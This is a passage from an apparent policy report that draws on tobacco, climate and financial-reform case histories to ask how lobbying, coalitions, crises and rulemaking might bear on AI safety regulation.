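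The settlement was weaker as health policy. It funded a foundation for anti-smoking education but, as *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) reported, otherwise put no restrictions on how states spent the money. Many used it to fill budget gaps. *Smoke-Filled Rooms* points out that the payments depended on cigarette sales and worked like an extra tax of about 40 cents a pack, so smokers, rather than the companies' shareholders, bore most of the cost. This arrangement probably discouraged smoking, but it also gave state governments a reason to want people to keep buying cigarettes.

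Advocates still disagree about whether they should have taken the 1997 deal. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a friend of Myers, wrote a book arguing that advocates "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the deal with later laws and court judgments and found that advocates had won many of its policies anyway, along with several stronger ones. The main policy they had not won was FDA regulation.

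Both accounts come from participants in the quarrel or people close to them. Givel and Glantz counted policies, so their method doesn't measure how many people started smoking while advocates waited for the FDA to get its powers. But the deal would have limited the lawsuits that kept pressure on the companies. In 2006, in a case brought by the US government, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009.

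The collapse also shows how little room there can be for a bargain. The companies would sign only if the deal was better for them than fighting in court. Each tougher clause that Koop, Kessler and their allies won made the deal worse for the companies, and nobody knew how much the companies would accept until they walked away.

### A treaty that limits contact with the industry

Members of the World Health Organization adopted a treaty on tobacco in 2003, and 164 countries had ratified it by mid-2009. The United States signed it but did not ratify it. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that member countries adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to hold the meetings in public where possible or publish a record. They also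 advise governments to keep anyone who works for the industry off bodies that set tobacco policy.

An American case shows why advocates wanted such a rule. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up a working group on smoking that included tobacco company representatives. Judge Kessler found that the companies used their seats to learn what the government was doing and tried to neutralise the group's plans to test cigarettes' effects on animals.

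Article 5.3 limits the tobacco industry's access to officials, one of the main things that lobbying money buys. But no international body can fine a government that ignores it, and the guidelines are only advice on how to comply. The governments that most need this protection may also find it hardest to apply. *The FCTC Turns 10* notes that the wealth of the big tobacco companies is far greater than many poorer countries' economies, so a health ministry that refuses a meeting may face pressure from a finance ministry that wants the investment.

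### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. Myers's organisation and other health groups then worked for a new law, and this time Philip Morris supported them. Congress passed the law in June 2009. The list of provisions in the table comes from Glantz and colleagues.

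| Subject | What advocates gained | What they conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | The FDA can order companies to reduce it | The FDA can't require zero nicotine or ban cigarettes |
| Flavours | A ban on strawberry, chocolate and similar flavours | Menthol stayed legal |
| New products | The FDA must approve them before sale | Products on the market by 15 February 2007 were exempt |
| State and local powers | States and towns can regulate marketing, sale and use | They can't set standards for the product itself, except on fire safety |
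| Scientific advice | A 12-member committee reviews proposed rules | The industry got three seats without votes |
| Warnings | Large graphic labels on packs | Nothing specific |

Philip Morris had commercial reasons to support the law. It led the market, and requiring approval for new products made it harder for rivals to catch up. Glantz and colleagues add that the company had been planning for FDA regulation for more than a decade, and hoped regulation would improve its public image and shift some legal responsibility to the government. This is an example of Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, with Philip Morris as the bootlegger and the health groups as the Baptists.

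Even Glantz and colleagues, who opposed the deal, call the law's graphic warnings and its repeal of advertising pre-emption a clear step forward. They object most to the seats for the industry, which they say violated Article 5.3, and to requirements that the FDA consider factors such as technical feasibility and smuggling, which they expected to produce years of lawsuits. They also thought advocates had stuck to terms negotiated when Republicans controlled the government and could have asked for more after the 2008 election, though nobody can test whether a tougher bill would have passed.

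They were right to predict delay. Companies challenged the graphic warnings in court, and packs still didn't carry them 15 years after the law. The government proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 but withdrew it in January 2025. Some of this delay was political, so a law without Philip Morris's clauses might have led to similar delays.

### Two tobacco taxes in California

California voters rejected a cigarette tax, Proposition 29, in June 2012 and approved another, Proposition 56, in November 2016. The tobacco industry raised more money than its opponents both times, so comparing the two votes is a rough test of how much a funding gap matters.

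| | Proposition 29 (2012) | Proposition 56 (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed increase per pack | $1 | $2 |
| Raised by opponents | at least $47 million | $71.0 million |
| Raised by supporters | less than $20 million | $34.5 million |
| Votes on the measure | 5.2 million | 13.9 million |
| Share voting yes | 49.8% | 64.4% |

The 2016 funding totals come from the California Secretary of State (2017), and the result comes from *2016 California Proposition 56*. The 2012 totals are less exact. *The tobacco tax fight is different this time around* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) put the industry's advantage in 2012 at more than four to one. But *Who is Funding the Statewide Ballot Measures?* (Fair Political Practices Commission, 2012) counted just over $66 million across both sides, with nearly $48 million going to the main opposing committee. If supporters raised most of the remainder, the advantage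 was closer to three to one. In 2016 it was about two to one.

Polls are the first evidence for the view that campaign money affected the results. In March 2012, 67 percent of likely voters supported Proposition 29, according to PR Watch's *Big Tobacco Cash Floods California to Defeat New Tax*. The measure lost by about 24,000 votes after months of advertisements about how the state would spend the revenue. In 2016, support for Proposition 56 fell only slightly, from 59 percent in September to 56 percent in late October. A campaign official had told the *Los Angeles Times* that the measure would lose if the industry outspent the campaign by four to one again.

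The 2012 margin was only 24,000 votes, so almost any small change could have reversed the result, including a slightly smaller industry budget. A narrower spending gap is not enough to explain the four-million-vote win in 2016. Proposition 29 was on a primary ballot in 2012, while Proposition 56 was on the 2016 presidential election ballot and drew nearly three times as many voters. As a result, the industry spent only about $5 per vote cast in 2016, compared with $9 in 2012, even though its total spending had grown by half. New disclosure laws also made it easier to see that tobacco companies were paying for the opposition, and the 2016 tax mostly funded health care for people with low incomes instead of research.

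Other votes suggest that no fixed spending ratio decides the outcome. In 1998 the industry spent $29.4 million opposing Proposition 10, another California tobacco tax, and lost to a campaign that spent $7 million, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry influence and income decline* (1999). *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives* found that tobacco control advocates got the result they wanted on 76 percent of 42 state ballot measures on tobacco from 1988 to 2006. Yet Proposition 56 was the only one of four state tobacco taxes to pass in November 2016, according to KPBS. Money seems to have mattered most when support was not far above half and advocates couldn't afford to answer the industry's advertisements. They didn't need to match the industry's budget, roughly as Austen-Smith and Wright's theory of counteractive lobbying would predict.

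The advocates' donors had interests of their own too. The investor Tom Steyer gave more than $11 million, and opponents said he was promoting himself for a run for governor. Hospitals gave about $10 million and stood to earn more from a larger state health programme, so the industry's advertisements called the measure a "tax grab". Some of that criticism was fair, but the tax did what its supporters had promised. *Association of a major tobacco tax increase in California* found that the share of smokers who quit rose from 11.5 percent in 2014–2016 to 14.2 percent in 2017–2019, while it fell in states that had not raised their taxes.

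### How far the comparison with AI holds

The California Report uses tobacco to argue that companies with private knowledge of a product's risks can distort public debate unless they have to disclose it. It says independent experts should also check companies' claims, because tobacco companies misled people even when good evidence was public. The argument applies well to AI, since developers run many of the most important tests of their own models. But the report notes that many AI companies have published safety plans and called for transparency.

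By 1964 researchers had counted the deaths of thousands of smokers, while the catastrophes that frontier AI rules address haven't happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Tobacco executives denied in public what their scientists told them in private. Several leaders of AI companies, however, say openly that their technology could be disastrous, so there may be no hidden consensus for a leak to expose. Documents could still show that a company ignored a test result or concealed an incident.

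Lawsuits are harder to use against AI developers than they were against tobacco companies. Mississippi could sue over the Medicaid money it had spent treating smokers, but no state can recover the costs of a disaster that may never occur. A lawsuit over a smaller harm, such as a break-in by an AI agent, might get internal safety records into court. The plaintiffs would have to show that the records were relevant to that harm, and a company could settle early to keep them private.

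Cigarettes also had few defenders who claimed that they benefited the public. The industry could point to jobs, tax revenue and the freedom to smoke, but health groups welcomed lower cigarette sales. Most AI safety advocates don't want people to use less AI, and the California Report predicts that AI will bring large benefits in medicine, education and science. Seat belts, which the report also discusses, may be a better model for these advocates. Carmakers resisted seat belts at first, but seat belt rules made a useful product safer without trying to end its use.

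The local strategy only partly transfers to AI. Neighbouring towns can have different smoking rules without causing each other trouble, so the complaint about a patchwork of rules was weaker for restaurants than it is for AI. States are the nearest equivalent to the councils, and AI companies can lobby fifty state capitals far more easily than the Tobacco Institute could lobby 95,000 local governments. Like the tobacco industry, AI companies have also asked for pre-emption, in their case from Congress.

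A strict version of Article 5.3 would suit AI badly. Officials can do most of the work of reducing smoking without advice from Philip Morris, but to find out whether a model can help to build a weapon, they need to talk to the engineers who trained it. Governments could still adopt the milder parts, by publishing records of meetings and keeping company employees off the bodies that make final decisions.

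The most discouraging part of the tobacco case is how long it took. The 1998 settlement came 44 years after the industry founded its research committee, and the FDA got the power to regulate tobacco 11 years after that. An advocate who expects dangerous models within a decade can't wait that long. Tobacco advocates could at least strengthen a weak ordinance the following year where the law allowed it. The 1965 law took away that freedom for advertising rules, and advocates didn't regain it until 2009.

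## Case history: climate policy

Climate scientists have agreed for decades that burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet. Advocates of climate laws therefore had much stronger evidence than AI safety advocates have now, and they had large organisations and rich donors. Even so, Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022, and it repealed much of that law three years later.

### Ten dollars to one

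In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016. He searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade" and found 64,162 that used them. If a tenth of a sector's reports in a given year used the terms, he counted a tenth of that sector's lobbying money as climate lobbying.

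Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million, followed by fossil fuel companies at $370 million and transport companies at $252 million. Together with the main business associations, these sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

This ratio compares sectors, so it overstates the gap between opponents and supporters of climate laws. Utilities that burned a lot of natural gas lobbied for the 2009 climate bill because it would have hurt their coal-burning rivals more. Some companies joined both an alliance that supported climate legislation and a coal lobby that opposed it.

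| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $92.5 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $442.8 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $715.5 million |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315.3 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $228.9 million |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | $153.8 million |

Lobbying spending peaked when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress and had promised a climate law. Members introduced nearly as many bills in 2013–2014, but none could pass under divided government, and lobbying spending was less than a third of its peak. Opponents' spending when a bill has no chance is therefore a poor guide to what they will spend once it might pass.

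### What the companies knew

The oil industry copied the tobacco companies' method of keeping the public unsure about a scientific question. It funded think tanks and a few dissenting scientists, and reporters seeking balance quoted them alongside mainstream researchers. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, drafted a plan that soon leaked. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science".

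The fossil fuel industry's own experts were less uncertain about climate change than the industry was in public. A 1995 primer written for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, called the scientific basis for human influence on the climate "well established". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found that between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

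ExxonMobil has responded that its scientists published much of their work in journals. This is true, so calling the work "secret" is inaccurate. In 2019 a New York judge also cleared the company of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules, but that case was about the company's accounts and didn't settle whether Exxon had misled the public about the science.

### The alliance behind Waxman–Markey

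Congress came closest to a national limit on greenhouse gases with the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman–Markey after its House sponsors. The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, which would have capped total emissions and required companies to hold a permit for each ton they released. Companies that could cut their emissions cheaply could have sold their spare permits to those that couldn't.

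In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol describes the alliance that promoted cap and trade. Company heads and leaders of large environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) in 2007. Its members included General Electric, Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund. They expected some Democrats from coal and oil states to vote against any cap, so they needed Republican votes, which the companies were supposed to help win. The plan seemed sensible at the time, since both candidates for president in 2008 supported cap and trade.

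USCAP published a detailed blueprint in January 2009. To keep companies' support, the bill's sponsors agreed to give away about 85 percent of the permits in the early years instead of selling them. In June the House passed the bill 219 to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without the eight Republicans who voted for it.

The Senate was harder because opponents there can filibuster, blocking most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for a few months, until a Republican won the late Ted Kennedy's seat, but they never had 60 votes for an emissions cap. If, for example, ten Democrats from coal, oil and manufacturing states refused to support a cap, a party with 59 seats would have 49 votes and need 11 Republicans. Each concession that attracted a Republican could also drive away a Democrat.

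Opposition also grew after the House vote. Protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at town meetings that summer, and well-funded advertisements targeted undecided senators. Republicans who had supported cap and trade, including John McCain, abandoned it.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The spill hurt the Senate climate bill rather than helping it, because the bill depended on a bargain in which senators offered more offshore drilling in exchange for votes. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July. The Senate never voted on it, so nobody can settle how close it came to passing. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* puts it "just a handful of votes" short, while Skocpol thinks no version came close to 60 votes.

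### Estimating the effect of lobbying from share prices

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) estimated how much lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of passing. To do this, they needed to know what each company stood to gain or lose. Companies rarely state this honestly, so Meng and Rode inferred it from share prices.

At the time, people could bet online on whether Congress would pass a cap-and-trade law, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. Meng and Rode compared changes in those odds with changes in companies' share prices. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 0.2 percent of its value, compared with the rest of the market, whenever the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points. A rise from zero to 100 percent is ten times as large, so the law would cost the company about 2 percent of its value, or $200 million.

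Meng and Rode then matched these stakes with lobbying records. Researchers can't observe how many votes a dollar of lobbying changes, but they can compare what companies with different stakes chose to spend. Meng and Rode concluded that lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain.

Meng and Rode then used a game-theoretic model, which represents how rivals respond to one another's spending, to estimate the bill's chance of passing without any lobbying. It would have been 55 percent instead of 42, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They put the expected cost to society of that 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the law at about $460 billion.

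A drop of 13 points is large, but by the same estimate the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing even without lobbying. The figure also depends on how well the bettors judged the odds and how accurately the model describes lobbying. Because it is based on what listed companies stood to gain or lose, it can't capture everything done by environmental groups or by private companies such as Koch Industries, a major opponent of the bill.

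Meng and Rode suggest giving more of the free permits to the companies most likely to fight a bill. This might have won over some opponents, but critics already disliked how many permits the bill gave away.

### Insiders without a public behind them

Skocpol blames USCAP's strategy more than its opponents' money. The alliance bargained with companies and members of Congress but relied on advertising to reach the public. Few voters understood cap and trade, and when angry opponents filled the town meetings, supporters had no comparable network to answer them. She contrasts this with health care reform, which the same Congress passed. Supporters of that reform had built a coalition with organisers across the country to press legislators from the left.

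She also thinks USCAP misread the Republican Party. Conservative media and advocacy groups had turned many Republican voters against climate science by 2007. A Republican senator who feared a primary challenge had little reason to care what General Electric wanted, or even what most Americans wanted. On this account, the campaign to cast doubt on climate science only had to persuade Republican primary voters.

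Many of the bill's supporters gave Skocpol other explanations for its failure. Some blamed the recession, and others blamed President Obama for putting health care first. She replies that these excuses contradict each other, since the first implies that the bill could not have passed and the second that it needed only more help from the president. But both could be true, because a recession can make a bill harder to pass without making the president's support irrelevant.

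*Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (Legal Planet, 2013), an economist's response, calls Skocpol's account compelling but adds evidence for economic causes. Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising, and conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts did not vote for carbon limits. More organisers might not have changed the votes of members whose constituents depended on cheap coal power.

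The comparison with health care is also imperfect. Health reformers made insider bargains too, including one with the drug companies. Their bill also offered insurance to millions of people, whereas a carbon cap would have raised energy prices. One success and one failure are not enough to show which difference decided the outcome. Skocpol's argument is strongest as a warning against relying on insiders alone, and she accepts that advocates will still need to compromise with business.

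Her preferred design was "cap and dividend", in which the government sells the permits and sends the money to households, which would give voters a reason to defend the policy.

### Subsidies in place of costs

In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress instead relied mainly on subsidies to cut emissions. Companies got tax credits for wind, solar and nuclear power, for battery factories and for capturing carbon, and households got them for electric cars and heat pumps. The act set no cap on emissions and included only a few charges for pollution, such as a fee on methane leaks.

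The credits also gave unions a reason to support the law. The basic credit for a large power project was five times larger if the developer paid the area's usual wages and employed apprentices. Developers could increase the credit further by using American steel or building in places that had lost coal jobs.

Democrats passed the act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is limited to measures that mainly affect taxes and spending. The Senate was split 50–50, so the party needed all its senators and the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, had rejected an earlier plan that would have penalised utilities for adding clean power too slowly. He accepted subsidies, along with terms that favoured oil and gas leasing on federal land.

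The act's benefits for industry and workers helped hold a narrow majority together, but no Republican in either chamber voted for it.

### What survived the repeal

Republicans won control of Congress and the presidency in 2024 and used the same procedure to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. According to *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026), the act phased out the wind and solar tax credits, restricted others and cancelled most of the grant and loan programmes. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans, many with new factories in their districts, had asked their leaders to protect the energy credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 voted for it.

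Observers disagree about how much of the Inflation Reduction Act is left. Bittle (2026), in *Biden’s climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*, calls the outlook for climate action dark. The Center for American Progress's *Lessons From Implementing the Inflation Reduction Act* (2026) says that Republicans repealed most of the law's historic provisions. Bermel counts most of the tax credits as still in place. Politico's *How $600B of Biden’s clean energy funding escaped Trump’s cuts* (Blaeser, Storrow and Tamborrino, 2026) found that the government had more trouble reversing spending than tax breaks. One reason is that Congress mostly cancelled money that agencies had not yet committed, so early contracts protected some projects better than political support did.

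Bermel used a computer model to compare the power sector under the new policies with what it would have been under the old ones. On average over 2025 to 2035, the new policies preserve:

- 74 percent of the new clean power capacity;
- 71 percent of the new clean electricity;
- 67 percent of the cut in emissions.

These figures overstate how well the law has survived. They count everything built since 2021, including plants finished before the repeal, and the model leaves out the permit freezes and stop-work orders that have delayed projects since. Bermel also attributes the direction of the energy transition to falling technology costs and growing demand for power, with policy affecting its speed. Farber (2026) similarly argues in *What We Know About Trump’s Impact on Clean Energy* that technologies already spreading worldwide are hard to stop. A solar farm that makes money without a subsidy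 will survive the repeal, so its survival isn't evidence that its owners had political influence.

The pattern of cuts is better evidence of whether a policy's benefits protect it. Council on Foreign Relations' *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act* notes that Congress kept incentives for geothermal energy, advanced nuclear power and grid-scale storage while gutting those for wind and solar. Wind and solar were the larger industries and had many projects in Republican states, but President Trump attacked them by name, while nuclear and geothermal power had Republican supporters. Benefits seem to have protected the incentives for industries the governing party already liked, and to have done much less for the rest.

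### State laws that lost their force

Advocates already had a warning from state laws on renewable energy. About 30 states required utilities to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes followed what happened to clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio after they passed.

Stokes argues that legislators and lobbyists often misjudge what a new law will do, a problem she calls the "fog of enactment". Utilities and fossil fuel companies may accept a target that looks harmless, then attack it once they see the costs. They can lobby legislators directly, or change who holds office by funding primary challengers and turning a party's voters against the law.

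Ohio's legislature passed a renewable energy standard almost unanimously in 2008. The legislature froze the standard's targets in 2014 and cut them sharply in 2019, in a law that also subsidised nuclear and coal plants. Federal prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015. Wind companies accepted this partly to avoid a new tax on their electricity.

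Texas was a more encouraging case for a long time. Its 1999 law required a modest amount of renewable power, and wind companies passed the target years early. By then, the companies and the landowners who rented them land had enough money and members to help defend the policy. A law's supporters need time to build this strength before its opponents regroup, so a target that starts ten years after passage is likely to leave the law with few defenders when they do.

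### Lawsuits against oil companies

Since 2017, states and cities have also sued oil companies, seeking damages for climate harms and accusing the companies of deceiving the public. None of the lawsuits had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). A post from Columbia Law School put the number of pending cases at more than 30.

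The future of local governments' climate lawsuits depends largely on a case that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn a week earlier, after critics called on him to step aside because he owns stock in oil companies (Whitehurst and Daly, 2026, *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*). A 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado decision in place. The court had not announced a ruling by late November.

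The companies argue that federal law governs emissions that cross state borders, and that elected officials should set climate policy. Boulder says it wants compensation for local damage and isn't trying to limit production. Justice Elena Kagan called the case "Chapter 3", after the lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies. The companies' lawyer called it "a different book", because everyone suffers from climate change and people all over the world contribute to it. He has a point, since Boulder must connect its losses to two companies among thousands of emitters, while a state that sued tobacco companies could start from its bills for treating smokers.

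The oil and gas industry is looking to lawmakers as well as judges for protection from climate lawsuits. Republicans in Congress have introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act to block such suits, and Utah has passed its own shield law. Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Unveil Climate Liability Shield Bill for Oil, Gas* quotes two oil trade groups that want to stop a "growing patchwork of state laws and lawsuits". Opponents of state AI laws also use the word "patchwork". AI safety advocates who sue can expect their opponents to seek pre-emption long before any suit wins money.

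### Who would gain from AI safety rules

Some companies would benefit from an AI safety law too. If Congress required an outside audit of every frontier model, and ten developers each paid $20 million a year for audits, audit firms would earn $200 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 people at $200,000 each. Those audit firms would lobby to keep the law. Cybersecurity companies and insurers might also benefit.

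But auditors would be weaker political allies than wind companies. Wind companies can sell electricity without a mandate, while most of the demand for audits might disappear if the law were repealed. Auditors would therefore care a great deal about keeping the law but have little power to defend it, and their jobs would probably cluster in a few cities whose representatives already favour regulation. They would also want more audits whether or not the audits found anything, which makes them what Yandle calls "bootleggers", groups that support a rule because they profit from it. Legislators could reduce the risk of useless audits by requiring auditors to publish their findings and letting an audit requirement lapse if the audits find nothing useful.

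Companies that buy AI may be better allies. A hospital or a bank can't test a frontier model for hidden faults, so it gains if the law makes the developer do so. Every congressional district has such buyers, and many are already influential. They would still have to believe that the tests were worth a higher price, and no climate law is a close precedent for recruiting them.

Congress could also pay for safety, for example by covering small developers' audit costs or funding government testing. These measures could pass through reconciliation with 51 votes. A requirement to report incidents probably couldn't pass this way, because its effect on the budget would be incidental. Subsidies also leave the harmful activity legal. Bermel warns that building clean power is not the same as closing fossil fuel plants. Similarly, a grant for safety testing would not stop a developer from releasing a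 model that failed.

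## Case history: financial reform, and what crises do for regulation

President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, the broadest reform of American finance since the 1930s, on 21 July 2010. The next day, Harry Reid gave up on the Senate climate bill. The same Congress had worked on both bills, and both had rich opponents, but the banks had just needed a public rescue and voters were furious about it.

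### A proposal written before the crash

American financial firms lost enormous sums in 2007 and 2008, mostly on assets tied to home loans. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund.

In the summer of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to check the safety of loans as another agency checked that of household goods. She pointed out in *Unsafe at Any Rate* that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could refinance its home with a mortgage that had the same chance of putting it on the street.

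The presidential candidate John Edwards soon added the idea to his platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. Bar-Gill and Warren (2008) defended it in scholarly terms in *Making Credit Safer*, arguing that the law treated loans only as contracts when it should also treat them as products. In November 2008, Warren and Tyagi (2008) repeated the toaster argument in *Protect Financial Consumers*, when readers had much more reason to care. The Obama administration proposed a consumer agency the following June, and Dodd–Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

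This is close to the sequence Kingdon described, in which a proposal is ready before a problem and a favourable mood give it a chance. But other proposals that were ready failed. In April 2009, with the crisis near its worst, the Senate voted 51 to 45 against letting bankruptcy judges reduce homeowners' mortgage debts. In 2010, it rejected a limit on the size of banks by 61 to 33. Both measures would have cost banks more, and more directly, than a new agency that had not yet written any rules.

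The Volcker Rule, named after the former central banker Paul Volcker, came later than Warren's idea. It bars banks from proprietary trading (trading for profit with their own money) and limits their stakes in hedge funds. Public Citizen traces it to a January 2009 report by the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financial figures. As Krawiec recounts in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the administration and many economists had dismissed such a ban as unnecessary and unworkable. Obama adopted it in January 2010, when he needed to answer complaints that his reform was too soft on large banks.

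### The coalition and what the banks lost

In 2009, more than 200 groups, including unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations, formed a coalition called Americans for Financial Reform. Its members could share the work of reading a very long bill. The coalition says in *Our History* that it led the campaign that strengthened and passed Dodd–Frank.

The coalition has always been much smaller than its opponents. Legis1 puts its lobbying spending at just over $3.6 million since 2018, or less than half a million dollars a year. Finance, insurance and property companies together reported more than $400 million a year in lobbying while Congress was writing Dodd–Frank. The years differ, and many of those companies also lobbied on other issues, but the gap was still several hundredfold. The coalition has wealthy supporters too. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Americans for Financial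 Reform*, notes that the Democracy Alliance, a left-of-centre donors' group, has promoted the coalition's work.

The banks still lost several big fights. They came under a new consumer regulator funded by the Federal Reserve, so Congress couldn't cut its funding through the yearly budget. They had to put many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) through central clearing houses. Retailers had also lobbied hard for a cap on debit-card fees, and large banks had to accept one.

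The exemptions went mostly to businesses with a presence in every congressional district. Car dealers escaped the consumer bureau's authority, and banks with $10 billion or less in assets escaped its regular examinations. Wall Street had more money than either group but was far less popular.

We can't tell how much of this the coalition caused, since the crash would have hurt the banks' standing anyway. But the final bill got exactly the 60 Senate votes it needed to overcome a filibuster, so even a small contribution may have mattered. Republican Scott Brown cast one of those votes after getting the bill changed to let banks invest up to 3 percent of their capital in hedge and private equity funds.

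### Rule-writing after the crowd went home

Congress left much of Dodd–Frank for agencies to complete. The act required new rules in 148 provisions and allowed them in another 182. Culpepper's theory predicts that industry will regain influence at this stage, when few voters are watching.

Krawiec tested part of that prediction by studying the Volcker Rule between July 2010, when Obama signed the act, and October 2011, when agencies published a draft rule. Researchers usually know little about this stage of rulemaking, but five agencies had begun to publish logs of whom they met.

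| Who met the agencies about the Volcker Rule | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks, asset managers and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing them or their trade groups | 35 |
| Financial trade groups, lobbyists and policy advisers | 32 |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 |
| Others, namely Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 |

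The industry accounted for 93 percent of these contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as everyone on the other side. The table probably counts some meetings more than once, because law firms usually attended with their clients. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* separately counts at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with reformers, which is still about six to one.

The public wrote far more letters than the industry. A council of regulators received about 8,000 comments, but 7,316 used a form letter from a campaign by Americans for Financial Reform, Public Citizen and U.S. PIRG, a consumer group. Another 515 came from individuals who wrote their own. These averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". Most expressed anger at banks without suggesting how to define proprietary trading. The longest comment, from the securities industry's main trade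 group, was 19,500 words.

Reformers got little help from two groups they might have hoped would support them. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, but they asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to invest in them. Pension funds and other large investors, which the rule was meant to protect, mostly stayed out of the debate. Advocates who expect an industry to divide should check where its firms get their money.

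A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, groups the study with others that find rule-making biased towards regulated firms. But Krawiec measured attempts to influence the rule, not whether they succeeded. Banks also had a legitimate reason to ask for meetings. A bank that buys bonds to sell to customers looks much like one that buys them as a bet, and regulators had to learn to tell the difference.

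Reformers eventually sent detailed comments. In *We Tell the Financial Regulators*, U.S. PIRG describes a 72-page letter it signed with Americans for Financial Reform and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. Occupy the SEC, a volunteer group that included former finance workers, sent 325 pages. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reports that the industry called the draft "unworkable" and warned that it would make raising capital more expensive. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades it had described as hedging, and regulators tightened the rule's exemption for hedges. A second, smaller scandal gave reformers another chance to influence the text before it was finished.

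### Delay, lawsuits and partial repeal

The Volcker Rule was due to take effect in July 2012 even if regulators had not finished writing it, as Silver (2012) noted in *Volcker Rule comments*. But banks had a two-year transition period, so the deadline put little pressure on anyone. Regulators finished the rule in December 2013.

Some delay came from the difficulty of the work, and some from politics. Republicans won the House in November 2010 and urged regulators to go easy on the banks. The financial industry had more than 2,000 lobbyists, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Meet the Banking Caucus, Wall Street's secret weapon in Washington*. A former agency head said legislators could threaten a regulator's budget, call him to testify and "make your life pretty miserable".

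Companies also went to court. In 2011, an appeals court struck down a rule on shareholders' right to nominate directors because the regulator had not properly assessed the rule's costs. *He Who Makes the Rules* describes the fight over a rule on "position limits", which would stop a few large traders from dominating a commodity market. A judge threw out the rule in 2012, and regulators did not adopt a replacement until 2020. Regulators need lawyers and economists to defend a rule years after the campaign for the law has ended.

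In 2018, Congress repealed part of Dodd–Frank with votes from both parties. It raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, and freed most small banks from the Volcker Rule. Small banks had reasonably complained about compliance costs, but the higher threshold also eased the rules for much larger ones. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for the change, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve said in its own review that weaker rules and weaker supervision had both contributed. Stricter rules might still not have saved the bank, because regulators' standard tests had not focused on a sharp rise in interest rates.

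### A regulator that exists but does little

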